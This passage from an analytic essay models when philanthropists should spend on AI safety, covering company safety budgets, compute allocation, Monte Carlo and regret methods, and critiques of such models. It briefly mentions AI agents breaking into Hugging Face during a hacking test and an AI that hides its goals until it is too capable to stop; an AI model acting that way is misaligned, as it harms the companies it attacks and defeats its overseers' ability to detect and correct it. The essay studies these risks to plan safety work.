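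By the same argument, preventing minor failures could also displace later safety spending. Visible failures frighten companies, governments and the public into more safety work, and the pressure fades once that work prevents further failures. One such failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The break-in gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety.

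This second claim is harder to act on. Governments may respond late, too weakly or too strongly. An AI that hides its goals may produce no visible failures until it is too capable to stop. According to the argument itself, measures to contain AI systems become very important once those systems could take over without them, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

Displacement changes the running example only if it affects direct work and recruits' work differently. With the outside money from year five and a 10% chance of AI each year, m* is 0.26. If companies would have done 80% of the direct work anyway but none of the recruits' work, m* falls to 0.052, close to the rate of the field-builder who gains one recruit per 20 person-years. If the recruits take company jobs that others would have filled, their work is displaced too, and m* can stay as high as 0.26.

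Outside work can also make philanthropic work more valuable. Suppose a funder in Cook and Corlouer's model has equal weights on research and influence, 100 units of research, 10 of influence and the default substitutability. If outsiders double the research, the next unit of influence adds 40% more to preparedness than before, while the next unit of research adds 14% less. Safety research inside companies is therefore a reason to spend more on influencing how companies use it and less on producing similar research.

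Philanthropists can also persuade AI companies and governments to spend more on safety. If companies and governments do ten times as much safety work as philanthropists, raising their effort by 1% adds as much work as a 10% rise in philanthropic effort, provided the extra work is equally relevant. An early project that produces no lasting research could still be worthwhile if it leads companies to spend more on safety or governments to require such spending.

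### How much companies spend on safety

The most useful recent figure is Anthropic's first estimate, that safety work used 6% of its AI research computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed regular public reporting on how it divides its computing power. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic called the 6% conservative because computing power that contributed equally to safety and capabilities was counted as capability work.

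*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If six percent of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety computing in those six months, or $700 million a year, not counting salaries. This estimate applies one week's share to six months of spending, some of which was not for research, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. But Cook and Corlouer's figures imply that the whole philanthropic community spent at most $120 million on AI risk in 2022, so Anthropic's safety computing alone may now cost about six times as much.

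Staff numbers are harder to compare with these sums. The September 2025 count of the safety field lists 30 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the technical total. Published research is another possible measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify companies' publications by title, but warns that the sources differ. Google DeepMind's index of papers probably shows more accurately how its researchers spend their time than the posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites do for theirs.

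None of these measures shows how much of the work matters for existential risk. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving offensive answers counts as safety work in many budgets but would do little to control a system more capable than its overseers. A useful test is whether the work would still lower the risk if AI were capable enough to take over without safeguards in place. Research on detecting deception might pass, while work that only makes current products more reliable probably would not. If a third of the $700 million goes to work that passes, the relevant sum is about $230 million, still almost twice the 2022 philanthropic figure.

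The growth of company spending matters more for timing than its present level. Anthropic's spending on computing power quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the safety share stays at 6% and spending keeps growing much faster than philanthropy, then the later AI arrives, the larger K is. This favours early direct work, just as outside money starting in year five does.

### Commitments after the Hugging Face incident

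Anthropic's sample week began just as the Hugging Face attack ended, so that week was too early to show how the company responded. The public commitments since then mostly concern oversight. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have independent auditors and a board committee check the controls. OpenAI said it would publish regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models.

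The accord sets no minimum for safety computing. A legal minimum could matter far more than government research grants because it would apply to companies' much larger budgets. A government AI security institute that tests models or does its own research adds to total safety spending as a philanthropist does. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic had to devote a third of its research computing to safety, it would spend about $3 billion a year more on safety, by the same rough conversion.

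Voluntary promises are a less reliable guide to future spending. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent AI. Such a pledge soon covers only a small share of a company's computing power if the total grows quickly. The Indian Express, in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which is a real sacrifice. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make such sacrifices, and notes that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

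Anthropic also plans to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $48 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Spending a tenth of that on AI safety would exceed the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed for the whole community.

### Who should give up computing power for safety

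In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where a company should find more computing power for safety and when to use it. He uses the 18-month takeoff scenario from his earlier paper, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The company starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. A regulator can take at most 11.5% of the value customers would have received during those 18 months, and delays are still limited to one year.

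If customers give up the same share throughout, safety can rise to almost 15% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. If the company instead puts more than a third of its computing power into safety at the start and returns to 5% halfway through the capability range, customers lose the same amount and the chance falls to 51%. Early knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage, and early computing power is worth less to customers because the models are weaker and there is less of it.

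Taking the computing power from capability research would also give safety researchers more time before each new system arrives, but customers would wait longer for better models and for the computing power freed when capability research is finished. In Gan's main calibration, some of the computing power should also come from capability research if customers could use less than 63.5% of the company's computing power after the takeoff. Above that figure, it is better to take it from customers.

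This result depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power instead of 50%, slowing it sacrifices less value than cutting customer services, however much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. These figures fall on either side of 64%, but they include free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share may still be below it. How Gan values customer services matters even more. When he makes their value diminish faster, using an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the 63.5% threshold for customers' later use rises to 240%, so capability research should always contribute. With an exponent of 0.75, the threshold falls to 43%, and customers should contribute even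 if they could never use more than their present share.

The timing advice is more robust. Early safety spending is still best under Gan's main timing assumptions unless safety research becomes much more productive as AI advances. Gan also tested rules that fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the ten cases where safety work does not speed up capabilities, the best fixed rule came within 0.28 percentage points of the best rule chosen with that knowledge. If safety work does advance capabilities, not knowing this in advance can lead to a loss of almost six points, because the effect on capabilities changes how much safety the regulator can afford.

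Gan does not include philanthropists, but we can add one who produces enough knowledge at the start to cut the danger at every later stage by 1%. At full speed, this lowers the 75% chance of catastrophe by 0.35 percentage points. If the company's early safety programme has already lowered the chance to 51%, the same contribution also lowers it by 0.35 points. The company's extra work leaves less danger to remove but makes humanity more likely to survive what remains, and here the two effects cancel.

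If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the company's programme lowers it to 14%, and the value of the philanthropist's contribution falls from 0.22 points to 0.13. Company safety spending therefore reduces the value of a philanthropist's contribution much more if the original risk is low. People who think catastrophe is likely have less reason to expect company budgets to make their early research redundant, as long as companies would not have done the same research.

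## Varying all inputs at once and choosing robust schedules

A funder has to set a budget while unsure about every input: the deadline, the difficulty of the problem, the growth of its capital and how much AI companies will spend. Monte Carlo analysis replaces the single guess for each input with a range, then scores spending plans in many scenarios drawn at random from those ranges.

### Scoring one plan in many worlds

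The analyst gives every input a probability distribution. The computer then draws one value for each, say a median AGI date of 2034, capital growth of 12% a year and a 6% chance of success today, which describe one possible world. It runs a spending plan in that world and records the score. After thousands of draws, the average score estimates how well the plan does overall, and the spread shows how often it does badly. The analyst then tests other plans on the same draws and compares the averages.

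The schedule has to stay the same in every draw, because a real funder doesn't know which world it is in. It would therefore be a mistake to find the best schedule for each world separately and then average the spending rates.

Using the same draws for each schedule also makes comparisons more precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across worlds, the average of 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as many of the differences between schedules. When two schedules are tested on the same 100 worlds, much of this noise cancels, because an easy world raises both scores.

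In November 2022, Cook extended Cook and Corlouer's post with an analysis that varies nearly all the inputs to their spending model at once. It also lets investment returns fluctuate, so capital can shrink. Among plans that spend a fixed share of capital every year, half on research and half on influence, the best rate is 4 to 6%. Among plans that change rate in 2030, the best spends about 8% a year before then and about 6% afterwards. Cook also tried plans with four separate periods but warned readers not to take that result too seriously, because the optimiser needed more steps and samples.

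He calls all the results preliminary for the same reason. They also depend on his distributions, which date from 2022, and he recommends that readers enter their own. Many forecasters have since adopted shorter timelines, which would probably raise the rate for the first period.

Cook selected these policies for their average score, though he presents them as robust. A policy can have the best average and still do badly in many worlds if it does very well in a few.

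### Why the rates are lower than 12%

With a single best guess for each input (a medium problem and a 2040 median), the recommended rate in the spending model is about 12% a year until 2030. The simulation's rate is lower, at 4 to 6%, but much of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of plan.

The 12% is an average over the first eight years of a schedule that can change every year, whereas a fixed rate has to last for the rest of the century. If capital eventually grows by 8.5% a year, a funder that always spends 12% a year loses about two-thirds of its money over thirty years, while one that always spends 5% nearly triples it. A funder restricted to one rate therefore has to choose a low one to have money left in case AGI arrives late. If the funder can switch to a second rate after 2030, the first rate rises to 8%.

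The simulation also allows spending after a fire alarm, which probably lowers the recommended rates because it makes saved money more useful.

Uncertainty about growth may also favour saving. If capital grows at 20% a year for ten years, a given share of it will buy 1.8 times as much research at the end as at the start, using the model's default returns to spending. If growth is equally likely to be 5% or 35% a year, the average is 2.0 times as much. The effect is small, and nobody has separated it from the other effects by running the simulation with one feature removed at a time.

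Averaging over uncertain inputs can also raise a recommendation. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* describes a model by the economist Charles Jones of how much a purely selfish population should spend to reduce AI risk. His simple calculation gives a lower bound of 1.8% of GDP, while his simulations average around 8%. The gap is partly due to the first figure being a lower bound, but a plan chosen using average inputs also generally differs from the one that does best on average across the possible inputs.

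### Which inputs cause the disagreement

The same kind of simulation can show which inputs matter most. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of a model's output, Y, among its inputs. The first-order index of an input X is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

To calculate the first-order index of an input X, we hold X at one value, average the output over all the other inputs, and repeat for other values of X. The more these averages differ, the higher the index. An index of 0.5 means learning X would remove half of the output's variance on average. The total index also includes every interaction between X and the other inputs. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every input except X.

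The running example is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the deadline is in 5 or 15 years, the nearsightedness rate is 0.03 or 0.23, the field's growth rate is 0.1 or 0.3, and recruits either bring in others at the field's growth rate or bring in nobody. Suppose also that all 16 combinations are equally likely. The break-even rate, m*, then ranges from one recruit per 5 person-years to one per 5,300. Because this range is so wide, the table divides up the variance of the logarithm of m*.

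| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 53% | 65% |
| Whether recruits bring in others | 14% | 24% |
| Nearsightedness rate | 13% | 18% |
| Growth rate of the field | 4% | 11% |

The first-order indices add up to 84% of the variance, and interactions between inputs account for the other 16%. Interactions matter most for the growth rate, whose total index is almost three times its first-order index. With a known deadline, growth affects m* only when recruits bring in others. Growth would therefore appear irrelevant in a one-at-a-time analysis that started from the case where recruits bring in no one else.

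The deadline also affects the decision itself more than any other input does. For a field-builder who gains one lasting recruit per 20 person-years, direct work is better in seven of the eight combinations with a five-year deadline, but in only two of the eight with a fifteen-year deadline.

These percentages depend on the ranges as much as on the model. If everyone agreed that the deadline was 14 to 15 years away, its index would be close to zero, even though m* would be just as sensitive to it. An analyst who chooses overly narrow ranges will therefore misjudge which inputs matter.

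None of the four main timing models comes with published Sobol indices. The usual method of computing them takes N(k + 2) model runs for sample size N and k inputs, so 1,000 samples and 40 inputs require 42,000 runs. That is practical when each run scores a fixed schedule. It would be much harder if each run had to search for the best schedule, especially with a solver that sometimes stops at the wrong one.

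### Inputs that move together

The standard calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, which is unlikely for AI. A short timeline makes a fast takeoff more likely and leaves governments less time to respond. If AGI arrives early because existing methods were enough, today's research is also more likely to be relevant. Drawing each input separately produces many implausible scenarios, such as one where AGI arrives next year after decades of further growth in outside spending.

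A better method is to sample a scenario first and then sample inputs that fit it. Cook gives two example scenarios. In one, scaling up current AI systems is enough to reach AGI, and in the other, researchers still need difficult new insights. Each scenario could have its own distributions for the deadline, the takeoff and the depreciation of research.

Correlation also makes the indices harder to interpret. If short timelines and fast takeoffs nearly always occur together, analysts cannot tell from the data which of them changed the recommendation, and the first-order indices can add up to more than 100%. One remedy is to group the correlated inputs and calculate a single index for them.

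### How much better timelines are worth

Since the deadline matters so much, a funder might want to pay for better forecasts. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, to a medium forecast from Metaculus, with a median of 2039, for a medium-difficulty problem. He found the best schedule for each forecast and scored each schedule under both forecasts, using the main spending model and the alternate model, in which a funder builds up capacity and converts it into direct work.

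| Model | Schedule designed for | Score if timelines are short | Score if timelines are medium | Loss if the forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 | 26% |
| Main | Medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 | 16% |
| Alternate | Short timelines | 0.134 | 0.148 | 32% |
| Alternate | Medium timelines | 0.113 | 0.217 | 16% |

The last column, calculated from Cook's scores, compares each schedule with the best one for the forecast that turned out to be right.

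In the main model, a funder that goes from being sure of medium timelines to being sure of short ones improves its score by 20% when it changes its schedule, while the opposite change improves the score by 35%. The post's summary reverses the order, giving 40% for a move to short timelines and 20% for a move to medium ones, which are the figures given earlier for the spending model. The scores are a better guide than the summary because they agree with the rest of the post, where Cook writes that the gains are greatest for people who are very confident in short timelines but mistaken, especially if the problem is hard.

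This makes sense in a model where money grows quickly, because a funder that has saved too much can still spend later if AGI has not arrived, while one that has spent too early has lost the money and its growth.

Revising the schedule gains almost nothing when the probability of short timelines changes by less than ten percentage points, or even from 40% to 60%, because a schedule that is best at one probability is nearly best at neighbouring ones. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the probability, so an error a tenth as large causes about a hundredth of the loss. A funder therefore has little reason to pay for research that might move its forecast from 50% to 55%.

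Cook doesn't report the score of a schedule designed for even odds, but we can estimate it from the table. The best achievable score rises from 0.172 to 0.213 as the probability of short timelines goes from 0 to 1, and the main model's four scores also determine the slope at each end. A smooth curve fitted to these values gives a score of about 0.183 at even odds, and the schedule would score about 5% below the best possible whichever forecast is right. Hedging would avoid most of the loss from planning for the wrong forecast, unless the best schedule changes abruptly as the probability changes, which Cook thinks happens in parts of the main model.

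The same estimate gives the value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the truth before choosing. At even odds, a funder that knew which forecast was right would score 0.193 on average, about 5% more than the hedged schedule. In Cook and Corlouer's results, 10% more starting capital also raises the score by about 5%. Settling the question would therefore be worth roughly $400 to $500 million to a funder with $4 billion. Real research on timelines would be worth less because it would never settle the question completely.

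People who are already confident about timelines should expect to gain less from learning the truth, although they would gain more if they turned out to be wrong. Someone who gives short timelines a 90% probability has only a 10% chance of being surprised, and their expected gain is at most about 2%.

Cook says he is less confident in these results than in his earlier spending rates, and he expects smaller gains if the other inputs are uncertain too. His schedules also assume that the funder learns nothing more about timelines except whether AGI has arrived. A funder that can revise its plan next year loses less by starting with the wrong one.

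### Choosing by regret

In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result possible in the same circumstances. The losses in the table are regrets, expressed as percentages. The minimax regret rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest, without using probabilities. It selects the medium schedule in both models because that schedule never loses more than 16%.

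A funder willing to use probabilities would minimise its average regret instead. In the main model, the short schedule is better when the probability of short timelines exceeds 61%. This threshold is 56% if we average the absolute losses in the score instead of the percentage losses. In the alternate model, it is 67% or 77%, because capacity grows faster than money and using capacity up early loses more.

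These thresholds assume that success is equally valuable whenever AGI arrives. Forethought recommends weighting each scenario by its probability and its leverage, which is the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario occurs. Its estimates of how good the future would be without an AI takeover are higher for 2035 than for 2027 or 2045. If we value the medium scenario using the middle of the 2035 estimate, the 56% threshold rises to 64%, while using the middle of the 2045 estimate lowers it to 51%. The median date of the medium forecast, 2039, lies between those two years.

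Cook notes that even the medium schedule calls for spending much faster than the community did in 2022. The table therefore helps a funder choose between two fairly fast schedules. The advice to spend more than the community was spending held under both forecasts.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, such as climate change and long-term water supply. Analysts start with a plan, rather than with settled assumptions as in most forecasting exercises, and test it in thousands of plausible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions, for example by adding a hedge or a signal for changing course, and test it again. Decision-makers consider probabilities at the end,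 when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for them to prefer another plan.

The running example tests a plan to recruit, at a rate of one lasting recruit per 20 person-years, against 16 combinations of inputs. The plan fails mostly when the deadline is five years away, and otherwise only when recruits bring in nobody and research ages slowly. A better plan would start with recruiting and move people to direct work if signs of a near deadline appeared. It would also track whether recruits bring in others, which few people would otherwise think to measure.

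One criticism is that the analyst's choice of futures influences the result much as probabilities would. The share of simulated futures in which a plan succeeds would change if the analyst included more futures with short timelines, so success in 70% of them does not mean a 70% chance of success. People who favour expected value argue that it is better to state rough probabilities openly, so that others can dispute them.

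Minimax regret, which analysts often use alongside this method, is also fragile because a single extreme case can determine the choice. Using absolute losses in the 16 combinations, the rule favours recruiting, but its worst-case loss is less than 1% smaller than that of direct work. The worst case for direct work has the field growing 90-fold in fifteen years. If we decide that this is impossible and remove it, the rule favours direct work instead. Looking for a plan that does acceptably in most futures would be less fragile, but it requires deciding what counts as acceptable.

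In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Toby Ord objects to a more personal kind of regret. One of the 14 common mistakes he lists is choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good. People imagine spending years on a project and then seeing AI make it pointless. They would feel like a "chump", he says, but the project could still have been the right choice given what they knew. Lempert's regret is calculated rather than felt, but the minimax rule has the same fault when it gives an unlikely disappointment as much weight as a likely one.

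### Ord's portfolio

In *Broad timelines*, Ord recommends handling uncertain timelines with a portfolio of work spread over many possible dates. He thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his short timelines, at the time gave a 28% chance of AI matching top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. By his estimates, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

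Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against early AI. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and may be betting on AI arriving early. He uses a book as an example of how little value a long project may lose. The book needs about five years to be written and published and to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time once AI timelines are included.

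A simple calculation shows what a hedge of this kind might look like. Suppose a community divides its effort between work that helps only if AI comes early and work that helps only if it comes late, with logarithmic returns to each. If the early case has probability p and a unit of success in it is worth k times as much, the best share for early work is

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With equal stakes (k = 1), the share equals the probability, so a 20% chance of early AI calls for 20% of the effort. If early success is worth three times as much (k = 3), the share rises to 43%. It exceeds half only if k is above 4.

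A commenter on Ord's *Broad timelines* accepts that timelines are very uncertain but thinks most people should still focus on short ones. If the chance of early AI is 20%, that focus makes sense only if work aimed at early AI has more than four times as much at stake, or remains useful if AI comes late. The commenter expects such work to do little harm if timelines are long. Another reader disagrees, pointing out that AI companies use the possibility of short timelines to justify pushing ahead with more capable systems. The commenter is most sympathetic to the argument that people should also work on making the future better, beyond preventing catastrophe, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late.

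In the interview, Ord adds that a community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period, but individuals don't need to hedge and can specialise in the period that suits them. He estimates that the risk of AI coming too soon could cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half. The project would still be the right choice for someone who could do ten times as much good with it. The formula doesn't account for such differences between people, which may matter more than the exact split.

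### RAND's case against planning only for short timelines

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues addresses governments more than philanthropists. Language models wrote most of its first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. The review contains no simulation of the kind Lempert developed, so its advice is best read as a set of arguments not backed by a tested model.

One of these arguments concerns the common claim that preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm will be obvious. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation will still have produced useful expertise and ways of testing AI systems. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the harms of too much caution are harder to see. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones, hold back defensive uses of AI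 and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Taken to extremes, the claim can justify almost any amount of spending on safety, because there is always some chance of a catastrophe.

In terms of regret, their objection is that people leave some of the losses out of the table. A philanthropist who funds research too early mostly wastes money, as in Cook's model. A government that regulates too early can also impose costs on everyone else, so it may have much greater regret if it acts on a forecast that proves too short.

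They recommend separating policies that are useful on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. Technical expertise in government, independent testing of AI systems and forums for international cooperation are useful on any timeline. The policies that depend on timelines include strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense mainly if AI is close, and waiting to see how jobs change, which makes sense mainly if it is not. But for security, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building the means to test for it too soon.

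The review also proposes signals for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is well below that second threshold, although the two definitions may not match. But Sarma and colleagues advise against responses that start automatically when a threshold is crossed, since AI has already passed many milestones without much change in policy. Without automatic responses, governments keep their flexibility but can also easily do nothing.

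More seriously, they acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. Institutions that take five years to build are not robust to a deadline two years away, however useful they would be in 2035 or 2050.

### Safety measures that are ready at any time

In its 2025 paper on its technical approach to AGI safety, Google DeepMind considers it plausible that very capable AI will exist by 2030. It therefore aims for an "anytime" approach, with safety measures it could put in place quickly if needed, so it concentrates on measures that fit into how developers already train AI systems.

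Such measures cover the early deadlines that a slow institution would miss, without requiring a decision about which forecast is right. They are weaker if AI takes longer. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before his essay, and he advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less enthusiastic about methods that depend on the details of today's world. A safety measure designed for current training methods could be ready at any time before 2030 but obsolete by 2035. Expertise in testing AI systems would probably survive such a change better, but it takes longer to build, so a portfolio that covers both dates has to include both.

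## Whether the models only restate their assumptions

Varying every input to a timing model does not change the equations its builders chose. Cook guessed the inputs to the spending model, some in about five minutes, and he and Corlouer combined them with a success curve that nobody has measured. The resulting advice included spending 12% of capital a year until 2030. A critic could say that the guesses and the curve determined that figure in advance, and that solving differential equations on a computer only made it look like a discovery. A funder who would ignore the same guesses in conversation might still move millions of dollars because of the 12% figure.

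Climate economists have argued for years about whether their integrated assessment models only restate assumptions. These models combine climate science with economics to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, asked what we can learn from these models and answered "Very little." Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, compared William Nordhaus's estimate of $11 a ton with the figure of over $200 that follows from Nicholas Stern's analysis. Most of the gap exists because Nordhaus discounts future harm at a higher rate than Stern does. Pindyck argues that once we have chosen a discount rate, we hardly need the model.

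Pindyck makes a similar complaint about the equations. Nordhaus's model uses a formula with a squared term to turn warming into lost income, and Pindyck says that no theory or data support it. A cubed term would be just as defensible. If we set both versions to give a 2% loss of income at 3°C of warming and ignore the formula's other term, the loss at 6°C is 7.5% with the squared term and 14% with the cubed term.

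Pindyck thinks people give such models undeserved authority. He cites the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which predicted economic decline as natural resources ran out. These models were a few simple claims with growth rates attached, and they left out how rising prices reduce resource use and encourage substitutes. But people trusted them because solving them took a computer.

The objection that the models only restate their assumptions can mean three different things. The advice may follow so obviously from the premises that the model adds nothing. The inputs may be so uncertain that a modeller can get any answer. Or the modeller may have chosen equations that lead to a welcome conclusion.

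### Advice that follows too easily

Dickens thought the first version of his donor model "trivialized the question", because a donor who can buy only AI safety research should obviously spend a lot on it. Giving value to leftover money lowered the spending rates but did not change the direction of the advice.

"Spend faster if AI is coming sooner" seems obvious without a model, but it holds only if the funder can succeed in the early scenarios, a condition that is easy to miss without working through a case. Suppose AI will arrive in year 10 with a probability of 60% and in year 30 with a probability of 40%. A funder can succeed in year 10 only by spending everything now, on research that will be out of date by year 30, and can succeed in year 30 only by saving. Spending now is better, by 60% to 40%. Now move half of the year-10 probability to year 1, when nothing the funder does can help.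 AI is now expected sooner, but saving is better, by 40% to 30%.

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, accept that a model contains no more information than its assumptions. They see modelling as a kind of argument that people carry out with equations, computers and other tools because they cannot do it in their heads. Most of us need pen and paper to multiply two three-digit numbers. The product follows from the numbers, but we still learn something by calculating it.

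On this view, a model can restate its assumptions and still be useful if the reader could not have seen the conclusion without it. In the running example, if AI has the same chance of arriving every year and recruits bring in others at the field's growth rate, the break-even recruitment rate equals that yearly chance. Anyone who knows this can discard the model, as Pindyck suggests for the social cost of carbon. But few people would guess that the field's growth and the ageing of research make no difference to that rate.

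### Inputs that allow almost any answer

The complaint about inputs is largely right about exact figures. In the 16 combinations tested for the running example, the break-even rate ranged from one recruit per 5 person-years to one per 5,300. In Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, his colleagues' guesses gave results from 0.12 to 153. Both ranges are wide enough that a modeller could have chosen inputs to get the answer they wanted.

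Pindyck argues that Monte Carlo analysis does not solve this problem, because if we do not know how one variable affects another, putting arbitrary probability distributions into an arbitrary equation teaches us nothing. He took three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should pay to prevent it. The running example has the same weakness, since two distributions for the deadline with equal means and standard deviations gave break-even rates that differed by a factor of two.

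This criticism partly applies to Cook's simulation, because his figure of 4 to 6% a year summarises his beliefs about the inputs and is no better supported than they are. But "nothing" is too strong, because Cook could hardly have worked out in his head what those beliefs implied together. Pindyck himself used a model to compare the three distributions, and learned from it that the mean and variance were not enough.

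Timing models also have one advantage over climate models. Economists disagree about the discount rate in climate models partly because they disagree about what we owe to future people, which no observation will settle. The growth of the safety field and the speed at which research goes out of date are matters of fact. Researchers could estimate both much better than they have, so it is useful to know that the models' advice depends on them. The difficulty of making AI safe is also a matter of fact, but we may not learn it until it is too late.

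Pindyck lists the replies he expects from economists who defend climate models, such as Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant. They might say that all models simplify, and that people need a model to keep track of how the parts of a complicated problem interact. They might also say that experts who give advice without a written model still have one in their heads, so it is better to make it explicit.

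His own proposal accepts part of the last reply. He would ask experts how likely a few disasters are and use simple arithmetic to get the expected loss. For example, they might give a 20% chance of losing a tenth of world income, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half. The expected loss is then 7.5%, and anyone can see how much each disaster contributes. The dispute is therefore mostly about how complicated a model should be. Cotton-Barratt's ratios are transparent in this way, unlike Cook and Corlouer's model with its 40 inputs, but only the larger model could show that the effect of difficulty depends on the timeline.

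### Equations that suit the conclusion

None of the four main timing models shows signs that its authors chose the equations to get a particular answer. Convenience had more influence on the choice. Dickens first spent about 200 hours on models in which humanity faces a risk of extinction in every period, but he could not find the best schedule for any of them. After a year away from the problem, he had a new idea and wrote a working program in an hour. The new model, which he considered less realistic, has only one possible extinction event. This assumption probably raises the model's spending rates, because a donor who expected more dangers after AGI would have another reason to hold money back.

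Cotton-Barratt described the form of his equations as his main contribution and treated the numbers as rough. Building two models that err in opposite directions guarded against bias, but both assume logarithmic returns, so any agreement between them would not support that assumption.

One way to detect a built-in conclusion is to check whether the equations could have produced the opposite one. In Cook and Corlouer's model, research grows with spending raised to the power 0.3, so more spending in a year always produces more research. The model can therefore show that fast spending is wasteful but not that it does harm.

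A reader's comments on their post revealed this omission. The reader described three conflicting reactions. One was that funders could do 5 to 35% more good over their lifetimes just by lowering their standards until they spent enough. Another was that 35% is small, and correcting other mistakes might gain as much. The third was that lowering standards so far would clearly be a terrible idea, so some part of the model had to be wrong. Another commenter asked whether the reader expected returns to fall faster than the model assumed. The reader then realised that the real objection was instead that spending so fast might do harm, for instance by giving the effective altruism community a reputation for waste, or that funders might already be paying for every project that seemed worthwhile.

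The model turned a general feeling that the advice was bad into claims that people can check, though it did not show who was right. For example, a funder can list the projects it rejected last year and ask how many would have been worth funding at a lower standard.

### Faster spending on serial research

If a result surprises its authors, they did not knowingly build it into the model. It might be a discovery, but it might also be an artefact of a convenient assumption, or a mistake.

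One result that surprised Cook and Corlouer was that a funder should spend faster if research is highly serial. Some algebra helps to explain it. In their model, research R grows according to

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λR,

where x is spending, λ is negative because research decays, and α is −0.5 for serial research, 0 by default and 0.5 for research that many people can do in parallel. If we define accumulated effort as Z = R^(1−α)/(1−α), the equation becomes

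dZ/dt = x^η + (1−α)λZ.

Spending now adds to Z in the same way whatever α is. α changes only how fast effort decays and how much research it produces. Effort decays at 4.5% a year if research is serial, 3% by default and 1.5% if research is parallel. Doubling Z multiplies research by 1.6 in the serial case, 2 by default and 4 in the parallel case.

So nothing in the equation requires one step to finish before another starts. "Serial" here means that returns to total effort diminish faster. This can be a good reason to spend early, because an early deadline leaves less time for effort to accumulate, so each unit of effort has a larger effect. It has little to do with Ord's reason for starting early, that some stages of research cannot begin until others end.

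The surprise may therefore be partly genuine, but changing α also changes today's price of research, by an amount that depends on the units. Cook and Corlouer call those units semi-arbitrary, so the price change is not meaningful. Replacing R^α with (R/R₀)^α, where R₀ is today's stock, would keep today's price fixed. Until somebody runs that version, we cannot tell how much of the result is an artefact of the units.

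### A peak after the most likely date

In Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, the funder's effort peaks after the most likely year for AGI. One commenter found this very counterintuitive and asked whether it was absurd enough to justify rejecting the model.

Spending that peaks after the most likely year for AGI seems less absurd once we look at what "most likely year" means. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived yet, the most likely year is always the current one, because AGI can arrive later only if it has not arrived already. Any funder who waits would then reach peak spending after the most likely year. On Cook and Corlouer's curve with a 2040 median, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, if it has not yet arrived, keeps rising for about three years after the most likely year, so the most dangerous year for people who reach it without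 AGI comes later than the most likely one.

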